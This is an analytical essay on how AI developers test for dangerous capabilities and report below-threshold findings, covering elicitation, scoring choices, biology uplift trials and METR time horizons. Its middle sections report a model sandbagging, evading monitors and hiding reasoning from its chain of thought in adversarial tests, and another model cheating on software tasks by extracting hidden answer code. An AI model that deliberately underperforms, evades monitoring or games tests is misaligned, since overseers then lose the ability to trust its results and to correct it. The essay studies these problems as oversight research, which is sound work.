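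The gap also varied greatly between models. Tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use such a system at all. A developer therefore can't measure the elicitation gap on one model and apply the same margin to its successor, which may gain far more from the same tools.

A small change to the prompt also mattered. The original left out that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 tries rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

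A retest can also make the gap look larger than it is. On a harder set of tests, which involved crashing a program, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.16 with the original prompt to 0.76 with tools and 20 tries. But Glazunov and Brand had also added software that made crashes easier to detect, and many of the generated programs contained a mistake that gave the model an easy way to crash them. Once they removed the mistake, the score with tools fell to 0.55. The fair comparison is with the model's score of 0.32 using the original prompt on the same corrected tests, with the same crash detection and 20 tries. Tools still helped a good deal, but the gap was 0.23 rather than 0.60.

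GPT-4 Turbo was still not a dangerous hacker. Glazunov and Brand thought that such systems needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. In the tests, the program always has a flaw and the way to reach it is always clear, whereas a real researcher spends much of their time working out where to look in a large system.

Meta's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the low scores did not support it, because a model that could solve all the buffer overflow tests had scored 0.05. Stein-Perlman also distinguishes between a conclusion being right and the evidence supporting it. Bhatt and colleagues were introducing a benchmark and demonstrating it with default settings, not deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. But a developer that made that decision this way would be right while its models were weak and would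 have no warning when they became capable.

In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman says that Meta used the same method in the next version of its tests and listed the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation.

#### Anthropic and METR

Stein-Perlman's second example concerns RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. A score of 0 means a model did no better than its starting solution, and 1 means it matched an expert's solution. Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported an average of 0.24.

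According to Stein-Perlman, METR had earlier scored 0.51 on the same subset with the previous model, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The fair comparison is with Anthropic's own score for that model, which was 0.21. On these numbers, METR's score was more than twice Anthropic's, and the difference of 0.30 is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from elicitation. Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed the real reason was weaker elicitation, but acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. Anthropic also ran very few trials, only four on one task, even though results varied a lot between trials.

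The example is weaker evidence than the Project Zero retest, where the same two people ran both set-ups and published the results side by side. Still, it raises the question of what caused the discrepancy, which Anthropic could have explained. If weak elicitation caused most of it, the same flaw might also have affected Anthropic's other tests of AI research skill.

#### Google DeepMind's rescoring

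In the third example, a model's score rose without new tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, according to Stein-Perlman. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

A jump of this size is less strange than it looks. The model had not improved, and the two numbers measured different things. If 0.15 were a plain success rate, eight independent attempts would give a 73 per cent chance of at least one success.

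All three examples involve models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show how large the gap is for current models, and it could be smaller. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that later models might need less help from special software because developers would train them to act as agents, though they called this prediction very uncertain. Even if they are right, a developer still has to choose how many attempts to allow, how long each should last and whether to count the average or the best.

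### Should the average or the best attempt count?

Google DeepMind's later results show how much can depend on that choice. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family of models, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged below the human baseline on machine learning research tasks. In two cases, though, its best attempts beat the best expert-written solutions. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

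Anthropic has used both approaches. When it tested Claude 3 Opus, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. The company explained, in a passage Stein-Perlman quotes, that a model with a 10 per cent success rate could probably be easily improved to do much better. On hard programming problems, it scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet by averaging over single attempts. The model solved an average of 9.65 of the 42 problems, or 23 per cent, well short of the 50 per cent mark.

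That average could describe two very different models. One solves the same nine or ten problems every time and never any others, so more attempts wouldn't help. The other has a 23 per cent chance of solving each of the 42 problems on any attempt, so with ten attempts at each it would solve about 93 per cent of them. The second model would easily pass a test that required one success in ten attempts, while the first would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the average.

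Whether a developer should count a model's best attempt or its success rate on the first attempt depends on how much a failure sets the attacker back. Someone looking for a flaw in a program they have downloaded can let a model try a thousand times overnight, and a crash shows which attempt worked, so the best attempt is the right one to count. Someone attacking a live system may get locked out or noticed after a few failures. A person following a laboratory procedure may lose weeks to each mistake and may not be able to tell which of ten procedures is right. In both of these cases, the success rate on the first attempt matters more.

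Anthropic's system card makes similar distinctions between kinds of cyberattack. According to the card, attacks on websites leave more room for error because an attacker can test them locally and failure has few consequences. It adds that real systems tend to resist repeated attempts to break in, and that a model which succeeds only once in many tries may be of little direct use to a novice who needs it to do everything.

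The same issue arises in tests on people. In one of Anthropic's trials, volunteers had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had decided that an average score of 80 per cent among those with access to the model would indicate dangerous capability. Its own staff averaged 57 per cent with the model and 27 per cent without it, but one person who used the model scored 91 per cent. A single high score may reflect that person's knowledge more than the model's help, and Anthropic reported that no participant produced a convincing plan free of critical errors. But the threat from rare individuals depends on the highest scores, which an average conceals.

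A model's score can depend on the length of each attempt as well as the number of attempts. When Glazunov and Brand allowed Gemini 1.5 Pro 32 steps per attempt instead of 16, its score on the uncorrected crash tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76, with 20 attempts in both cases. They also found that scores kept rising between 20 and 40 attempts. If a model's results are still improving when the testers stop, the final score partly reflects the testers' budget. A developer could report how the score changed as the length and number of attempts increased, so that readers could see whether it had leveled off.

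### Finding out why the model failed

Testers can learn more from a failure by reading the transcript, the record of what the model did. Some failures come from a lack of skill, and others from problems a user could easily fix. Stein-Perlman mentions models that give up too early or put an answer in the wrong format.

Anthropic found both kinds of failure in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model had to work out what a compiled program did, it could manage only the most basic steps, which looks like a real limit. In simulated attacks on large networks, it tended to stop after extracting only part of the data, but an attacker might be able to fix that by telling it to continue.

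Those simulated attacks also show how much a specialised tool can change the result. The model failed all four small network exercises with 30 attempts. It then attacked three larger networks of 25 to 50 machines using Incalmo, a system that handled the low-level details of an attack. With only five attempts, it extracted all of the target data from two of them.

The tasks were different, so this does not cleanly measure an elicitation gap. Anthropic also noted that Incalmo did not yet work outside those scenarios, and did not consider the result a sign of immediate danger. But someone who had seen only the small exercises might have concluded that the model could not plan an attack across a network at all, when at least part of its difficulty was carrying out the individual steps.

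A transcript can also show a success that should not count. In one exercise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the hidden text by searching the file system instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Counting such successes makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead a developer to add safeguards too early but doesn't cause it to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

Testers sometimes knowingly accept a limitation. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* reports that Google DeepMind, for security reasons, did not let Gemini 2.5 Pro use the internet in its cyber exercises. This is a reasonable precaution when testing whether a model can hack, but a real attacker would have the internet, so the developer should say how much it thinks the restriction lowered the score. In this case the scores were still high enough to trigger the company's early warning, and Google DeepMind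 responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. It reported that no model reached the threshold in the extra tests.

Barnett and Thiergart raise the harder problem that a model could look safe in every test and still be close to dangerous. A dangerous task may need several skills, and a model that narrowly fails a test of each one might pick up what it lacks while working, from examples or documents in front of it. Testers can partly address this by including tasks that combine the skills and by supplying the kinds of documents an attacker could find, but they can't supply material they don't know exists.

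### When a model may be holding back

The calculations so far assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model might instead detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Awareness doesn't undermine a capability test if the model still does its best. But a below-threshold finding is unreliable if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

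OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it may not be able to detect when the model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model could do so undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company gave the same warning in its shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release.

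The concession matters for any threshold that OpenAI judges a model like Astra to be below, because the evidence for that judgment is poor test results, which a model can produce by hiding a skill. It does not cast doubt on OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, because a model can't easily demonstrate a skill it lacks.

Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the test catches 90 per cent of the above-threshold models that try, but that one in ten above-threshold models underperforms undetected. The test then catches 81 per cent of above-threshold models, and the chance that a failing model is dangerous rises from 2.6 to 4.8 per cent. That chance is still low, but adding more tests wouldn't solve the problem, because a sandbagging model could fail every test of the dangerous skill.

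OpenAI replies that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It adds that, in its behavioural tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The company saw no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also accepts that it needs ways to examine a model that do not depend on the chain of thought.

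The point about instructions is fair, because a model that can sandbag when told to may never do so otherwise. But a developer who relies on this point is claiming both that the model lacks a dangerous ability and that it is not inclined to hide one. The developer needs separate evidence for the second claim.

The behavioural tests provide some of this evidence, although they have a similar weakness. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. It also clarified that its measure of how often the model reasoned about being graded or monitored covered only the written chain of thought. The measure would miss any such reasoning that the model did not write down.

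Outside testers may have less evidence to work with. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested four models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The testers examined both whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so. This separation is useful because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one. The testers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5.

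OpenAI's rule requires the company to overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound only if it detects the sandbagging, and the Astra results suggest that detection can fail. A stricter rule would apply the cautious bound whenever a developer could not show that its methods would catch sandbagging. Under that rule, a developer might be unable to conclude that its strongest models are below a threshold, at least until it had better methods.

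Developers can also try to bring out a withheld ability by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous skill before they test it, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this may work where people can supply good examples, such as known security flaws. Developers can't rely on it for undiscovered kinds of attack, because they have no examples to train on.

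## Do the tests cover what the threshold describes?

Better elicitation can't make up for poor coverage. If a threshold is about helping someone grow a virus but the test is a quiz about viruses, testers will learn only how good the model is at the quiz, even if they give it a thousand attempts and the best available tools. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model which answers 60 per cent of a test set correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from test sets.

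### Written tests in biology

Anthropic's biological threshold in 2025 covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Nobody can test that whole process, and the kinds of test that developers and researchers do run leave out different parts of it.

| Test | Who does the task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | The model | Whether anyone could use the knowledge |
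| Troubleshooting questions about failed experiments | The model | Whether a novice would know what to ask and could act on the answer |
| Computer-based tasks for novices | A person with the model | All physical work |
| Laboratory trial with novices | A person with the model | Obtaining equipment, joining the steps together, and everything after making the virus |

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had published. They found that automatically graded questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

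Some of these questions test something very different from what the threshold describes. One common set resembles a science quiz. In another, the model has to find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was more informative because its questions are about how to rescue experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent on the test's questions in their own specialities.

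Ho and Berg regard a low score on such tests as a good sign and a high score as ambiguous, which is how a rule-out test is meant to work. By mid-2025, however, models had close to perfect scores on most of the published tests, so developers could no longer cite low scores on them to show that a model was below the threshold. Ho and Berg did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was largely right to treat crossing the threshold as something it could not rule out.

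In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people, which is closer to what the threshold describes. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices would have scored about twice as high if they had copied each question into the model and accepted its answer. The model's own score therefore overstates how much it helped these novices, but a more trusting or better-trained user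 could have got more help from it.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the physical work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

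The participants had five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

With only nine successes, the trial could not estimate the size of any effect precisely. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The actual rate without models was much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

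Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). The interval includes 1, which would mean no uplift, so the trial does not establish that the models helped, but it also includes uplift large enough to matter.

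Whether an upper limit of 2.62 is low enough depends on what "significantly help" means. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic appeared to set the cutoff in its weapon-planning trial for Claude Opus 4 at five times an internet baseline of 25 per cent. That would be a score of 125 per cent, and Anthropic did not say how high scores could go. The laboratory result would support a below-threshold finding for the mid-2025 models if the standard is a fivefold increase, but not if it is twofold.

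The trial was still informative. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They forecast that 12 per cent of people would finish without models and 27 per cent with them. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

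The set-up could have biased the result in either direction. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models and could not study outside the sessions. Of the participants with access to a model, 40 per cent never uploaded an image to it. A determined attacker might also spend much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

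We also can't tell from the trial how much a 2026 model would help. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts and notebooks to find out why people had failed. They worked with colleagues at SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, and RAND, a US research institute.

In the original analysis, 56 people with access to AI models had requested the right DNA fragments but only 12 had assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method. The 12 who succeeded were 41 per cent of that group, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

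The 41 per cent may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the fragments can be chosen entirely on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. They think a new trial could find more uplift. Until someone runs one, a developer can't use the 2025 result to show that a 2026 model is below the threshold.

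### Is hands-on skill a real barrier?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how to keep a cell culture free of contamination. If making a weapon depends on such knowledge, a model could answer every written question correctly and still be of little use to a novice.

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that safety assessments overestimate this barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance accurate.

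The Norwegian case shows that a motivated amateur can learn difficult practical work, but it involved chemistry rather than virology, and we can infer little from one success about how many others would fail. The poliovirus dialogues are evidence about the instructions models give, but they don't show whether a novice could follow them. In Active Site's trial, very few people finished, even though they had newer models than those in the dialogues. Wrong advice caused some of the failures, and a novice may be less able to spot it than the researchers who questioned the models about poliovirus.

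Ho and Berg agree that written tests miss physical skill, but say that virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. One of those obstacles is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, though quite a lot of people already have such access.

The disagreement is partly about which skills count. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak say that a person can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge, yet 55 per cent of people managed it with only the internet. But assembling DNA and producing a virus were much harder than the organisers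 had expected.

A developer that relies on this barrier is making a claim about who will use its model, and that claim is weaker for people who already work in a laboratory. Active Site tested only novices on established procedures. The trial's co-author thinks it is feasible to study whether AI helps expert teams with new designs, but substantially harder, because experts are more difficult to recruit and success is more difficult to define. Such studies matter for OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology, because a trial of novices provides little evidence about dangers with no ready precedent.

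### The ceiling on METR's software tasks

For AI self-improvement, one of the best-known measures of progress is the time horizon, which METR calculates from a set of mostly software tasks.

METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, gives the tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. o3 would therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 110 minutes. The figure does not measure how long o3 can work unaided.

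To locate the halfway point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take an expert eight hours or more. Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

A simple version of the curve shows why five tasks are too few. Suppose a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is its time horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon would solve 71 per cent of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon would solve 86 per cent. On five such tasks, the first would solve 3.6 on average and the second 4.3, a difference that one lucky success could hide.

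METR warns that its measurements of models' time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours. The uncertainty was already large below that: Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on older ones.

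### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
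|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting all attempts in which a model cheated as failures could understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them all as successes could greatly overstate its ability. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed. METR did not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

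It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

This is an argument by comparison. Existing models have not automated AI research, and the new model is not much better, so it probably can't either. The argument is reasonable when the threshold is as far away as full automation, because only a very large error in the time horizon would change the answer. It is less useful for a lower threshold such as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below High for self-improvement, but METR's conclusion about Critical does not establish that.

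The argument also gets weaker each time someone reuses it. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, on-trend improvement over GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, is about four times that. If horizons double every four months, a model on trend has eight times the horizon of one from a year before. A series of small steps can cross a threshold without any single step looking unusual, so a developer has to say where on the trend the danger begins.

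New tests can restore some of the lost evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. METR had added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is better evidence against full automation than a high score on software tasks with an uncertain upper limit, because designing evaluations is part of AI research.

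METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. It compares how much people and AI agents must spend to get the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The task was to make a small language model train faster, starting from a version volunteers had already improved many times. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best achieved speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. A test like this can still distinguish between strong models after they have passed every ordinary task, though it covers only one narrow kind of research.

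Even a good set of tasks measures AI research indirectly. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining how much AI is accelerating progress inside a developer. This measure is much closer to what the threshold describes, but the developer holds the evidence. The evidence may also arrive late, since a company can measure an acceleration only once it has begun.

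### Was the tested version the one people use?

Testers may choose the right tasks but run them on the wrong version of a model. According to the METR post on the laboratory trial, companies often have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. To get more time, a developer can test an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The model may gain skills in the remaining training, so the developer can repeat the most informative tests on the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to both the final checkpoint and a version that OpenAI called "railfree".

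The models participants can use may change during a long study. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the trial does not measure the effect of any single model.

The tools around a model can change too. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, a task on which the trial's participants often got bad advice. Other companies may take months to build such tools on top of a model, so a below-threshold finding made on release day can become wrong even though the model has not changed.

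Safeguards also affect what a test measures, because a model may score low with safeguards on even though it has the skill being tested, just as it may refuse a task it could do. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Zhang and colleagues found their fourfold gain in accuracy with the models' existing safeguards in place, so people who got around the safeguards might have gained more.

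For AI research, the version that matters most is the one the developer's own staff use, with the company's code and computing power, possibly well before release. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, with outside access for ten business days. It tried to assess both whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model, but said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

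## What do capability reports say to support the finding?

People outside a company usually have to judge a below-threshold finding from the capability report. They need to know what the threshold is, which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how humans score on the same tests, and why the developer thinks the results put the model below the threshold.

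### The reports of 2025

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies reported results that often looked strong, then concluded that the model was safe without explaining why.

OpenAI's report on o3 didn't explain why OpenAI thought the model was below its High threshold, or what would have changed its mind. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of being able to give novices real help in making known biological weapons, an ability that would have made them High. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. It described the first as close to saturation, meaning that models had little room left to improve on it. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts.

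The finding could have been right, because a high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. But in that case the written tests could not support the finding, and readers had no way to tell what did support it.

Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its danger threshold for biology because the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It mentioned open-ended testing by experts, which might have shown this, but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it was stronger.

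Anthropic published threshold scores for many of its biology tests on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests the finding depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had said might be dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous too. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had said that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer a valid test for ruling out danger. It didn't repeat this for the Claude 4 models, and said only that they scored below the threshold.

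The cyber findings had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, but didn't say what would have been sufficient. Its deep research agent solved 70 per cent of them without the internet. Google DeepMind's results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but it didn't say what score would indicate danger either. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4 presumably did well, yet Anthropic still ruled out dangerous capability.

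A developer could reasonably have set the marks very high, believing that even an expert-level quiz score meant little. Tests are simpler than real work, and the laboratory trial with novices later found no clear benefit from access to mid-2025 models. But a developer who believes quiz scores mean little also has a reason not to rely on them, and should tell readers what the finding relies on instead.

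The Claude 4 report was long, but it was still one of those that Stein-Perlman criticised for not explaining their conclusions. It ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Some developers published much less. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that its spokesperson did not address whether government testers in the UK or US had examined the model. Google published its results later, when people were already using the model. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but did not share the results, so nobody outside the company could assess its finding.

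### Claude Opus 5.5 and the comparison with Mythos

By 2026, Anthropic was supporting many of its findings by comparing a new model with one it had already assessed. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) sorts chemical and biological capability into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

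Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had found to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's judgment, kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Those weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

This is a better argument than the one Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4, because it compares the new model with one below the threshold instead of one that might be above it. It also implies that the conclusion would change for a model without those weaknesses. But the argument holds only if Anthropic was right about Mythos 5.1 and an attacker could not work around the weaknesses.

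The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the previous Opus model's card, Zvi reports that Anthropic attributed that model's weakness in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer. An attacker might reduce both with better instructions, but someone who needs the model because they lack expertise may not notice the over-engineering. Anthropic could settle much of this by reporting how far its testers got when they tried to correct the weaknesses.

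Anthropic has used this kind of comparison for several models in a row.

- In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave the overall conclusion that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one.
- In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and development.
- In September, it placed Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1.

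If a new model is no more capable than an earlier one found to be below the threshold, that finding applies to the new model too. If the new model is even slightly more capable, the developer also needs to know how far below the threshold the earlier one was. Anthropic's summary doesn't include that margin.

Zvi accepted the comparison for Opus 5, provided Anthropic had confirmed that the model's lower price and higher speed made no difference. Price can matter a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. So an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two-thirds more attempts.

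Readers tracing a finding back also have to check that the threshold hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. A finding made under an old threshold may not hold under a new one, even if the model is the same.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

On AI research and development, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. It also says, based on internal measurements, that it has found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development work.

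METR has proposed this kind of direct measure, and Anthropic specifies a quantity that would change its conclusion. However, the executive summary doesn't give the measured acceleration, so a reader can't tell whether it was 1.1 or 1.9.

The finding also depends on how much of the speed-up is judged "attributable" to AI. Suppose a company's progress became 2.6 times as fast over a year in which it also hired more staff and bought more computing power. If those additions account for a factor of 1.4, and the effects multiply, AI's contribution is 2.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.9, which is below the threshold. If they account for a factor of only 1.2, AI's contribution is about 2.2, which is above it. These figures are hypothetical, but a modest disagreement of this kind about the effect of staff and computing power could reverse the finding. "Sustained" also requires judgement, since a company could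 double its pace for a month without being sure that it would last.

Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR, one of the outside testers, called its evaluation preliminary. The evaluation's five tasks included a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of tests of conceptual argument. METR did not set out to verify the company's threshold, so its work can make the finding more plausible but does not confirm the number.

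Zvi's complaint about the AI research finding for Opus 5 was that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and Anthropic was relying on "vibes". In February, he had agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the safeguards Anthropic chose for that model, but argued that the company's process for choosing them was breaking down. Measuring the pace of research partly addresses these criticisms, because a company's progress has no maximum score. But if Anthropic doesn't publish the measurement, outsiders still have to rely on its judgement.

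Anthropic can set out an argument in more detail, as it does in the August *Risk Report*. There it divides its case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to dispute. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A section on limitations follows the claims, and one limitation is that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

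### Four tests for Critical biology

OpenAI gives more numbers in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. It defines the Critical level in biology as the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or to complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached this level because the model scored below the marks set for four tests.

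| What the model had to predict | OpenAI's mark | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell would package | 0.600 or higher | 0.528 |
| How small changes to a human protein would affect its function | 0.60 or higher | 0.40 |
| Which coronavirus proteins would let a virus into the cells of which mammals | 0.75 or higher | 0.45 |
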